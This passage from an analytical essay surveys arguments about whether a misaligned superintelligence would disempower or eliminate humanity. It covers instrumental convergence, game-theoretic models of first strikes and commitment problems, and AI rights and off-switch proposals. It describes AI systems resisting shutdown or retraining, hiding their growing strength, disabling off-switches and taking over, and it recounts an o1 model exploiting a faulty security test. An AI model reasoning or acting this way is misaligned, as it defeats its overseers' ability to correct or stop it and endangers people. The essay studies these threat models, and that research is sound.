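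Thorstad distinguishes a further claim from Gallow's two, that machines would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Even if many machines would pursue power, they might not pursue that much. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also doesn't think slightly misaligned goals are enough to make a machine do something catastrophic. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to destroy humanity for that reason.

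To support this, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence that wanted only to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no, because its goal would be to save lives and not to create needless harm. The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what an AI would do, since many people who understand why burglary is wrong still commit it.

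Thorstad is more persuasive about theorems that count possible goals. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues imagined an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down for ever. If you list every way to rearrange the rewards among the states, at least as many arrangements favour entering a room as favour shutting down, because the rooms contain more states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. The theorem then implies that most goals favour Dreamland. Unless telling an AI about Dreamland would make it safe, we can learn little from counting states about what an intelligent agent would want.

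Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis without relying on Turner's model. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that gives it everything another option does and more. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney thinks all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power could come close to widening the range in this way, although he admits that the claim involves a good deal of idealisation.

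Gallow and Tarsney reach such different results partly because they describe the choice differently. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, so it can always do as well with more power as with less. Gallow's Sia may also care about how she reaches an outcome, and she might prefer to keep calculating pi rather than pause to seize the Earth.

Tarsney also accepts that most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Turning Earth into computers would give a machine more computing power but destroy the only planet known to have life. In such cases, we often can't predict the machine's choice from power alone. He thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the position machines would be in after a takeover.

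But power could also give a machine a reason to wait. If it could eliminate people whenever it liked, it could leave them alive in case it later found a use for them, and still have the option of killing them. Waiting would mean permanently losing some sunlight, but only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output each year. Over a thousand years, the loss would add up to less than a millionth of one year's output. This reason for waiting would be weaker if the machine could store good enough copies of people, as Consensus-1 does with its victims' brains.

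Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent can be rational without preserving its goals. If they are right, a machine might let an open-ended goal lapse, but more energy could still be useful to it while it had the goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. On one account, something promotes a goal if it makes achieving it more likely. Extra sunlight would then not promote the goal of a machine that was already certain to achieve it.

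### Machines that want only a little

Some goals need hardly any resources. Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or invent new technology, you would wait longer. A machine with the goal of keeping one data centre running at its present size might need a power station and some spare parts.

A machine with a limited goal might still want more resources to make success more certain. Suppose it wants to preserve an archive and has a one in a million chance of losing it. If doubling its resources would halve that chance, and it already had the rest of the Sun's output, adding Earth's sunlight would lower the chance by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. For a machine that wanted as many digits of pi as possible, the same sunlight would increase the number of digits by a fraction of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first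 machine's reason to take the sunlight would be about a million times weaker, so a very slight concern for people, or a little extra trouble, could outweigh it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue more generally that AIs might want power, but not strongly enough to seek extinction for it, just as a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals.

Yudkowsky doesn't think unambitious machines would solve the problem. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on. A single ambitious machine could be enough to bring the problem back. Suppose that 999 machines each keep to one power station, while another starts with one and doubles its total every year. After ten years it has 1,024, more than all the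 others combined. The others could stop it, but only if they noticed in time and cared enough to act together.

He also argues that training AIs to solve hard problems makes them tenacious. In a security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault, started the software itself and made it output the secret text the model was looking for. The chess program Stockfish likewise contests every pawn, without anything like human passion. A version that sometimes let you keep a pawn would be no simpler to build.

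These examples are good evidence that capable systems try hard, but not that they want an unlimited amount of what they pursue. Stockfish tries hard to win at chess, but it has never tried to gain anything outside the game. A company would pay well for an AI that worked tirelessly to cure a disease, but it wouldn't want one that went on to enclose the Sun. So competition between companies selects for persistence in doing what customers want. It would favour unlimited goals only if these were hard to separate from persistence, or if the machines had begun competing for themselves.

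Yudkowsky's technical reply is that a machine seeking only good-enough results might build a more ambitious one, because that could be the easiest way to get them. But if the first machine were also careful, it would see that the second might take its power station, and it would have other easy ways to get good-enough results. The argument shows that a machine's limited ambition might not last, which matters if it has to last for thousands of years.

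He has another argument that doesn't depend on successors. Training might give a machine a hundred different wants instead of one simple goal, and there would probably be at least one that more energy could always satisfy a little better. If each want had an independent 2 per cent chance of being open-ended in this way, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one was. The 2 per cent is invented, but the reasoning makes it hard to be confident that a complicated machine would have no open-ended wants. The same reasoning also works in people's favour, because one of the hundred wants might be a slight wish for humans to survive.

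### Whether machines would rather live in space

More than 99.9999999 per cent of the Sun's light misses Earth, and machines don't need air, soil or mild weather. In space they could collect sunlight without clouds or nights and keep adding radiators to shed heat. The sensible part of the accelerationists' argument is that a machine that had to choose one place for its industry would very likely choose space, at least once it could build factories there.

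A preference for space would protect people only if the machine had to choose between space and Earth. People who prefer the city to the countryside still farm the countryside. A machine with an open-ended goal could use both Earth and space, and it would leave Earth alone only if extracting anything from it took more resources than it was worth. That might be true for a while. If moving a tonne of equipment to an asteroid yielded more than clearing a city, the machine would go to the asteroid first, and it might have easier places to get resources for centuries.

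However, the machine would start with chips, factories and power stations on Earth, and it would need many more of them before it could launch a large industry into space. Meanwhile, the most accessible land and metal might be close to where people live, as they are by the end of *AI 2027*. The machine could build in deserts and accept a delay, but if it aimed to spread through the galaxy, even a short delay might lose it more energy than Earth will ever receive from the sun.

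People wouldn't necessarily be safe if the machine moved to space, either. If it took Mercury apart and built solar collectors closer to the Sun than Earth, they could block all of Earth's sunlight even if the machine left Earth itself untouched. The machine could then light Earth with mirrors or lamps, using about as much energy as Earth now gets from the Sun, but it would need a reason to do so.

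## Whether humans would be a threat worth removing

The danger people pose is the other part of *U*, what a machine would lose by keeping them, and it has little to do with how much land or energy they use. A machine that lost almost nothing by leaving people their sunlight could still lose everything if they switched it off. A few engineers in a single building might be able to end its plans if they had access to the power supply. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals. Murphy made an exception for dangers like these.

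Bostrom's pi machine would calculate no digits while switched off. Retraining would be just as bad for its goal, because the retrained machine would pursue a different one.

### Why attack can be each side's best choice

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the danger as a game between people and a misaligned AI. They start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. The company will often want to, since an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. If the AI resisted, the police and the government would side with the company. The company has too little reason to be careful, because it would get the benefit of the replacement, while the AI might retaliate against anyone likely to help the company.

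Each side can either attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein expect any attack to be all-out, because a half-beaten enemy can recover and strike back. They give the outcomes these values:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
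|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever people do, then, the AI does better by attacking, and the same reasoning applies to people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

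Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker can use the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of what both sides want, attacking is better than being attacked, and war is most destructive when both sides attack. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better.

The assumption that matters most is that the AI gets more by attacking peaceful people than by living alongside them. A machine with modest goals might not. Suppose that attacking peaceful people would bring it only 2,900, because it has little use for their resources, and that the other numbers stay the same. It would now prefer peace, but only if it trusted people to keep the peace too. If it thought there was a probability *q* that they would attack, attacking would be better when

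1,000*q* + 2,900(1 − *q*) > 3,000(1 − *q*),

which is true whenever *q* is more than one in eleven. So a machine that wanted nothing people had might still attack them because it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that they would attack first.

Salib and Goldstein designed their model for AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of winning a war against humanity. It therefore describes the period before a takeover better than the period after one.

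### A promise the machine can't make

Two sides that both expect fighting to leave them worse off should be able to find a deal they prefer. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would end up with 40 per cent on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

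The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational states might fight. One of his reasons is the commitment problem, in which two sides would gain from a deal but one can't credibly promise to keep it. This can happen when one side is getting stronger.

Suppose people and a machine are competing for a prize worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. People would have a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance later, because the machine is improving.

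| | Value of fighting now | Value of fighting later |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 | 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 |
| Machine | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 | 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 |

The machine offers to share the prize equally forever. Today this suits both sides, since each would get 50 rather than the 40 it could get by fighting. But later the machine could get 80 by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept less, and people would be left with 20 at most. If people foresee this, they have reason to strike early, while war is still worth 40 to them, even though the machine has done nothing wrong yet and may be sincere about its offer.

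The machine can work this out too. It would rather wait until its chances are better, but it can't wait if people are about to attack. If striking first raised its chance of winning today from 0.5 to 0.6, it would get 50 instead of 40, so it has reason to strike before people do. It also has reason to hide how quickly it is improving, because people would accept the equal split if they thought its strength was constant.

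More generally, suppose the prize is worth *V*, war costs each side *c*, and people's chance of winning will fall from *p* to *q*. Fighting now is worth *pV* − *c* to them, and the most that the machine would later have reason to leave them is *qV* + *c*. They have reason to strike early if

(*p* − *q*)*V* > 2*c*.

In the example, 40 is more than 20. If people's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.4, or if each side would lose 25 by fighting, they would do better to keep the peace. So the danger is greatest when power shifts quickly and each side would lose little by fighting. Salib and Goldstein mention the Peloponnesian War and the First World War as possible examples of wars that began because one side feared another's growing strength.

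The machine could remove people's reason to attack it if it could restrain itself, perhaps by limiting its own growth or leaving them a working off-switch. But people would need to check that it had done so, which is difficult when the machine is much cleverer than they are. They might examine the switch for years without finding the machine's way around it.

### Many small bargains

Salib and Goldstein argue that a contract between people and the machine not to attack each other would fail because nobody could enforce it. If the machine broke the contract and won, there would be no court left to hear a lawsuit and perhaps nobody alive to bring one.

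Threatening the machine with punishment wouldn't help much either, because a machine that already expects its owner to delete it has little to lose. A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. In the original game, if people attack and the AI doesn't, people get 5,000 and the AI gets nothing. Suppose the right shifts 1,500 of this to the AI, so that people can still make it work for them but have to treat it better. The AI would rather obey and get 1,500 than fight and get 1,000. People would also prefer this arrangement, because they get 3,500 from it and only 3,000 from leaving the AI alone.

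But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people would need more than 3,000. People also lose whatever the right gives the AI, so the AI would have good reason to suspect that they would take the right back.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights. An AI that wanted computing time for its own projects could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange. If either side broke the agreement, the other could sue, and the sum at stake would be small enough for a court to handle.

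The other two rights make the contracts worth having. An AI that couldn't own property might lose everything it had earned as soon as it was paid, and one that couldn't sue for harm might have to accept any offer that came with a threat. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent money to the accused couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchants.

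In their model, each trade between people and the AI is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, but it ends the trading for good. If they keep trading instead, each side has gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades. If both expect to trade at least that often, neither has reason to attack a peaceful partner.

This calculation ignores any preference for getting things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but if later trades are discounted too steeply, no number of them is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Frequent trading would keep *d* that high. A machine that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would need only about 84 trades a year, which it could easily make with billions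 of possible customers.

It is harder to justify treating the gain from an attack as one-time, because land and power stations keep producing after somebody seizes them. In the earlier example of the valley, the machine gained 30 units a year by trading with the inhabitants and 400 by replacing them, so the total gain from trade would never catch up.

The remedy can still solve the commitment problem if trade is valuable enough. Suppose people keep half of a prize worth 100, and trading with them is worth *T* to the machine. Once the machine is strong, it gets 50 + *T* from peace and 80 from war, so it has reason to keep its promise if *T* is more than 30. People can then believe the promise and have no reason to strike early. If the machine became certain to win at no cost, *T* would have to be more than 50, the value of the half that people keep.

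Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less violence between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most researchers find that countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to fight. These findings support the general claim, but in each case both sides were human, and neither could manufacture a replacement for the other.

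A closer comparison may be the small cleaner fish that feed inside the mouths of larger fish. The larger fish could swallow them but benefits more from having its teeth cleaned. It has no other way to clean them, and this protects the cleaner fish.

### Where the remedy could fail

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would stop protecting people if people had nothing left to offer. A machine might at first buy people's land and other resources peacefully, but after that they would have only their work to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could still last a very long time. As in Noah Smith's argument, this requires the machine to be short of something people don't need, such as computer chips. They accept that if it were short of energy, it would have a strong incentive to let people starve.

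They add that a more powerful machine might become less of a threat in this respect, since it could build fusion reactors and run short of chips rather than energy. But it could also build chip factories, so the reply gives some reason to expect a period of profitable trade but little reason to expect that trade to last.

The remedy also depends on courts that can enforce their judgments against a machine. This seems possible as long as the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Most judges, police officers and company managers follow the law by default, and Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes the law useful for coordinating millions of people. Even if the law didn't change what either side stood to gain, AI rights could show the machine that people intended to cooperate. This matters because each side in their improved game still does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack,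 so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A public commitment to AI rights could help bring *q* below one in eleven, the level at which a peaceable machine would attack.

A machine that could defeat the state could ignore the state's courts. It might still keep its contracts to avoid losing customers, but then the value of future trade would protect people, and the courts would add very little.

Another objection is that AI rights could hasten the defeat they are supposed to prevent, because a machine with money could buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a machine that would win a war would have reason not to start one if continued trade were worth more to it than winning. A machine would have to be extraordinarily powerful to win without risk and without damaging what it wanted. People on the verge of defeat could destroy their own resources,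 as retreating armies have burned crops. Salib and Goldstein also mention an automatic system that would do this after a takeover. Such a system would raise *c* in the earlier inequality, but only if the machine couldn't disable it first.

They also argue that rights would often make no difference. If the first AIs that people considered for rights could already defeat humanity with little loss to themselves, they write, "We are dead either way." At the other extreme, an AI that needed only some money to become dangerous could probably get it without rights, by persuading people to help or by copying itself across the internet. In the cases between these, they expect the benefit of giving AIs an incentive to trade to outweigh the harm from their extra wealth.

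This seems right about whether a determined AI could gain power, but it is less informative about how quickly. If legal wealth made people's chances fall from 0.5 to 0.1 sooner, they would have less time to find a better arrangement and more reason to strike while they could. Salib and Goldstein recognise the problem of sudden shifts, which is why they would deny AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. An AI that can buy computing time may find ways to improve itself anyway, so somebody would have to inspect how it used what it bought.

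Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs property and contracts has a compensating advantage. Because an AI would care about losing them, courts could punish it for violence, fraud or making itself more dangerous. Like the rest of the remedy, this would work best on a machine that was still weak enough to punish.

### How much risk a machine would tolerate

No machine can make the chance of human interference exactly zero, so it matters how large the chance must be before fighting is worthwhile. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works this out for a very simple case. A misaligned AI gains 1 unit in each period it runs. While people remain in control, they have a fixed probability *p* of permanently shutting it down in each period. The AI can instead "confront" them, at a one-time loss of *C* units. Confrontation always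 succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown. The AI values each period at a fraction *γ* of the one before, so a *γ* close to 1 means it is very patient.

If it cooperates, it can expect to gain

1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)),

and if it confronts people immediately, it gains

*γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

It has reason to fight if the second amount is larger. The first three rows of the table use Saklakov's examples, and the last applies his formulas to a much smaller risk of shutdown.

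| Patience (*γ*) | Risk of shutdown per period (*p*) | Gain from cooperating | Gain from confronting, before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 99.02 | 99 | None |

The patient machine in the first row would give up nearly 49 periods' worth of gains to remove a 1 per cent risk. The impatient one in the third row wouldn't fight even to remove a 50 per cent risk, because it gives too little weight to the future. The last row is more encouraging, because if people were very unlikely to shut the patient machine down, it would have no reason to fight them, even if it lost nothing by fighting. But people would then be giving up most of the protection that an off-switch is supposed to provide, and a still more patient machine would fight over even this small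 risk.

Saklakov then considers what people would do if they knew the machine's incentives. He concludes that no stable peace is possible if the machine loses nothing by confronting them, because they would expect it to attack and would try to shut it down first. If the machine would lose something by fighting, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. His proof is informal, and its conclusion is slightly too strong for the case where the machine would neither gain nor lose. Peace would still be an equilibrium in the usual sense then, though a precarious one, because neither side could do better by abandoning it.

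The results also depend on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. If the machine lost 1 unit by fighting and failure left it with nothing, the machine in the first row would need about a 52 per cent chance of success for fighting to be worthwhile. Saklakov keeps the risk of shutdown fixed, though people would probably be less likely to switch off a machine that had behaved well for years. He also gives the machine no benefit from waiting, so it either fights at once or never fights, which rules out a treacherous turn.

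In this model, a machine can confront people without killing them. It gets the full benefit if it disables the off-switch and makes sure nobody can build another. The model therefore gives a patient machine a reason to take over, but a reason to eliminate people only if it can't make itself safe while they are alive.

### Switching a machine off without destroying it

Being switched off would threaten a machine less if it could rely on being switched on again. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish an off-switch, which suspends an AI but saves its data so that it can resume later, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They are replying to the worry, shared by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and other prominent people, that giving AIs rights would make it harder to turn them off.

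Alexander and Simon suppose that an AI might one day be a legal person with a right to continued existence. Deleting it would violate this right, but suspending it would restrict only its liberty. The law already allows governments to do this to people for public safety, such as by quarantining those with infectious diseases or holding some suspects before trial. A suspended AI loses less than a prisoner does, because it doesn't experience the suspension or age during it.

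In the system they sketch, a trusted AI without rights of its own would watch for signs of danger and suspend any AI that showed them. A board of people and AIs would then review the case, and a representative the suspended AI had chosen in advance would argue for it. The AI could appeal, and the government would have to justify any further suspension at regular reviews. There is already a partial parallel in industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to keep the data of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

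Alexander and Simon argue that an AI with a believable guarantee of revival would lose less by accepting shutdown, perhaps less than it would lose by resisting. Saklakov's model can show how much difference this might make. If the patient machine with a 1 per cent risk of shutdown knew that each suspension would last ten periods, cooperation would be worth about 91 units to it instead of 50. The largest loss it would accept to take control would fall from nearly 49 units to less than 8, so many confrontations that had seemed worthwhile no longer would.

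It is hard to make the guarantee believable. A suspended machine can't enforce anything, and people who had suspended it for being dangerous would have an obvious motive to leave it off. Salib and Goldstein's objection to a right against deletion also applies here, since the burden of keeping the promise falls on people. Alexander and Simon think that fundamental rights, which governments can't revoke, may be more reliable than the commercial rights that companies have, but they leave the full argument to a companion paper.

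Their plan also allows courts to order retraining as a kind of treatment, though they expect this to be controversial. Retraining could defeat the purpose of the guarantee for a misaligned machine. A machine that wanted more digits of pi would gain nothing if people taught it to want something else and then revived it. It might accept a pause, but it would have the same reason to resist retraining as deletion.

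Alexander and Simon would probably not give rights to such a machine anyway. They suggest that an AI should count as a person only if it is strongly inclined to act morally and able to keep promises. They accept that an AI nobody could align would presumably resist being switched off. So their plan may help keep the peace with AIs that are already fairly trustworthy, but it helps less with the kind of machine assumed in the case for elimination.

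### When people can no longer do any harm

A machine has no reason to strike first against people who have no power to harm it. The threat from humans is its strongest reason to eliminate them while they still control power stations, armies and chip factories. But that is also when it has the most to lose by attacking, because it may need them to keep it running and they can fight back. In the earlier inequality, people's power to do harm raises *U*, but their usefulness raises *B* and their ability to resist raises *K*.

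During a takeover, machines might eliminate humanity if they couldn't tell who was dangerous, or if killing people was easier than disarming them. But if they could take over without killing everyone, they would then lose most of their reason to kill people pre-emptively. They would hold effectively all the power and have little to fear from off-switches, because people would no longer control the switches.

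People would still pose some danger, and even a tiny chance of disaster could matter to a machine with a great deal to lose. This is the reverse of the argument for keeping people as insurance. If people had a one in a million chance each year of rescuing the machine from a disaster, and an equal chance of causing one just as bad, the two would cancel out. The machine could improve the balance by keeping only a small group of people who were easy to watch.

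The main exception is that people might build a rival. With enough computers, electricity and knowledge, they could create another superintelligence without needing an army, and it could then do the fighting or bargaining itself. Suppose such a rival would end up with a thousandth of the Sun's output. If the chance of people building it were about one in two million, the first machine's expected loss would be about the same as if it left them all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A machine willing to give up that sunlight might still be unwilling to accept the risk of a rival.

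The danger of people building a rival machine would be greatest soon after a takeover, when they might still have data centres and engineers who knew how to use them. If the first machine doubled its resources every year, a rival that started with the same resources ten years later and grew at the same rate would always have about a thousandth as much.

The machine could deal with most of this risk by taking away people's advanced computers and the factories that make them. People lived without either until the twentieth century, although today's eight billion might struggle to feed themselves after losing so much of their industry. The machine would then have to make sure that nobody rebuilt the computers or the factories. A superintelligence should have little trouble noticing a chip plant, given everything that one needs.

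## Whether law among many machines would protect humans

A superintelligence could overpower people without advanced computers, but the rest of society can already overpower any individual, and people rely on law to protect them. If there were many machines of similar power, each would want the others to respect its property and keep their contracts with it, and the others might punish a machine that robbed or killed people. If they did, premise 3 of the case for elimination, that no law or rival would deter it, would be false.

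### Retiring among robots

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compared living among vastly superior robots to retiring abroad. When he asked his students what future robots they would want, most preferred weak, short-lived ones of low status. Experts at a workshop were happy to have powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots had the right values. Hanson pointed out that people who have to move to another country look for one where they can prosper and nobody will rob or kill them, rather than checking its citizens' values in a survey. A retiree has less need of a job but still needs to be safe. He thought people could live comfortably on their property if the robots settled disputes with people under the same law that they applied to one another.

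Many commenters asked why the robots wouldn't exterminate everyone, and Hanson answered them the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Any society could in principle kill its retired people and take their savings. He thinks this doesn't happen because it would be hard for a majority to organise, so the victims would have to own a great deal to make it worthwhile. Doing it once would make it easier to do again, and each member of the majority would worry about being among the next victims. Retired people also have friends, relatives and business partners who would warn them and might fight for them. In a 1994 essay, Hanson had imagined short people killing all the tall people one night and then wondering whether blond people would be next.

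A simple calculation shows how strong this worry would need to be. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and the machines take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. A machine with wealth *m* would then have *m*/(1 − *h*). If the precedent adds a probability *p* that the machine will later lose everything itself, it can expect to end up with

(1 − *p*)*m* / (1 − *h*),

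which is less than *m* whenever *p* is greater than *h*. If people owned a tenth of everything, a machine would lose by robbing them only if the precedent added more than a 10 per cent chance of ruin. If they owned a billionth, an added risk of two in a billion would be enough. So people might become safer as the machines grew richer, provided their share was still enough to live on. A billionth of the Sun's output would be plenty, since it is about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth.

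### Compromise and precedent

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that machines would grow rich within existing law because compromise usually costs less than war. In answer to Yudkowsky's example of Bernard Arnault, he points out that workers regularly earn more than $77 from billionaires. Some countries have no army, and their neighbours still don't invade. Barnett thinks people's weakness would make them easy for machines to kill, but would also give machines little to fear from them and so little reason to kill them. Because machines would be better than people at making money, they would soon own far more and have more to lose if property became insecure.

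The workers are a poor comparison for people with nothing to sell, since a billionaire pays them to do something he wants. Compromise might not protect such people either. In the earlier model of war, the most that a strong machine had reason to leave people was *qV* + *c*, where *q* was people's chance of winning a prize worth *V* and *c* was what the machine would lose by fighting. If *q* and *c* were both close to zero, the compromise that was better than war could still require people to hand over nearly everything. Barnett's argument can protect people who can't fight back only if most of *c* comes from the damage that robbing them would do to dealings among the machines.

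Guive Assadi develops this version in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have contract, property and tort rights partly so that they can hire people, but Assadi allows that machines may never want to hire anyone. In that case, people could live off land and shares. He asks why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and divide Alaska's private wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, among themselves. They would easily win a war against Alaska, and most Americans don't depend on Alaskans for anything. His main answer is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse.

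As evidence, he cites Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized nearly all the land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from the people running them. Taking shares from people who do no work wouldn't stop any work, unless the machines doing the work feared losing their own property too.

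In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan objected that machines that did useful work might see no threat to themselves in a rule that excluded only those who did none. Assadi asked him to imagine three kinds of AI, ranked from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. The A machines might still be useful when the others proposed to rob people, but newer models would eventually make them obsolete too. They would then be idle owners living on their savings, as people were, and would regret having agreed that idle owners could be robbed.

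The C machines might be confident that nobody would ever replace them. Filan supposed they did 60 per cent of the work and weaker machines did the other 40. Assadi replied that frightened workers might strike or demand higher wages, which could cost the C machines more than they gained from robbing people. But the C machines could take the weaker machines' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which no human conqueror can do with captured land. Assadi thought the weaker machines might wreck their own computers first, and that small, cheap AIs would always be better suited to some simple jobs. Much depends on how well a future society would protect its computers, which neither of them could say.

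### Why nobody robs the retired

Retired people are the best existing example of owners who keep their property without producing anything, but some of what protects them would be missing in a society of machines. Retired people vote, and in most rich countries they do so more often than the young. After a takeover, human votes would have no effect, and even without one, machines that could vote and copy themselves would soon outnumber people. Retired people also have children who love them. A machine might care about people too, but the argument that law would protect humans is supposed to hold even if it doesn't.

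The remaining reason for the young to spare the old is that they expect to grow old themselves. A worker of 30 who supported killing everyone over 70 would be agreeing to his own death in 40 years. Machines could be in a similar position if they became obsolete quickly enough. In a summary of his later work published by MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Hanson describes an economy run by software copies of human brains. These copies typically think 1,000 times as fast as people, and their useful careers feel to them like perhaps a century but last about five weeks by the calendar, so they would have a very real fear of becoming obsolete. They then retire to a slower speed, and he thinks they and retired humans would both care greatly about what comes next.

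Disabled people are a harder test of Hanson's argument. Anyone can become disabled, but a person born without a congenital condition will never have it. In 1940 and 1941 the Nazi government murdered more than 70,000 disabled people, while most other Germans kept their homes and businesses. In August 1941 Bishop Clemens von Galen warned in a sermon that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, then the old and soldiers who came home disabled could be next. This was the same argument, and it seems to have had some effect, because Hitler halted the main programme that month. But doctors went on killing patients less openly until the end of the war.

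### Law for machines only

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that two machines could agree that "this is mine, and that is yours" without agreeing that most of Earth belongs to people. They argue that robbing people wouldn't give a machine a reputation as a thief among other machines, just as seeing a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn wouldn't make you worry about doing business with him. Machines could consistently honour one another's property and ignore everyone else's, and Yudkowsky and Soares think any machine would much prefer this to pretending that humans own the planet.

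They also think machines could build trust in ways people can't. A machine might inspect another's mind to see whether it planned to steal, or redesign itself so that others could check it more easily. Two machines could oversee the building of a third that represented them both, or even merge with each other. People couldn't take part because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

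If this worked, it would undermine Hanson's argument. The precedent worries a machine only because it can't be sure who the next victim will be. If it could read the other machines' minds and see that they would rob people but never a machine, it could put *p* very close to zero.

Assadi doubts that inspection would be so reliable. He writes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that a machine that showed others how it worked might give away an advantage. Somebody could also hide a weakness in a jointly built machine while it was being built. These are good reasons to expect some mistrust, though a superintelligence would presumably understand neural networks much better than anyone does now. If people still owned a billionth of everything, robbing them would be worth the risk only if the machines trusted one another to within about one part in a billion. The machines might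 accept a slightly larger risk if they had another reason to want people gone, such as stopping people from building a rival.

To show how unstable human ownership might be, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where ordinary mice legally own most of the property. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, with no idea what it is for, and the human residents have to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they predict that the humans would come to hold nearly all the power.

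That prediction is surely right, but it concerns power and property, and mice live in every large city without owning anything. The example supports elimination only if owners who lose their property also lose the food and land they need to survive, which could well happen to people.

Unlike people, mice also can't understand an offer or go to court. Assadi prefers to compare people with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The seller couldn't explain how Amazon is organised, but Amazon doesn't take his cart, and he benefits from the simple kinds of property he does understand. He can also call the police, and Amazon's managers can't ignore them. The comparison therefore assumes that somebody stronger than Amazon would enforce a human's claim.

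Dead people are even more helpless than mice, yet courts carry out their wills, and some colleges still spend money the way donors who died centuries ago wanted. One reason is that living people want courts to carry out their own wills. The mice have no such protection, because nobody in their city expects to become a mouse. No machine would expect to become a human, but it might expect to become obsolete, so the reason machines gave for taking people's property would matter a great deal. Older machines would have cause to worry if the reason was that people were useless, but they could feel safe if it was that people were biological, so they would have good reason to prefer that rule.

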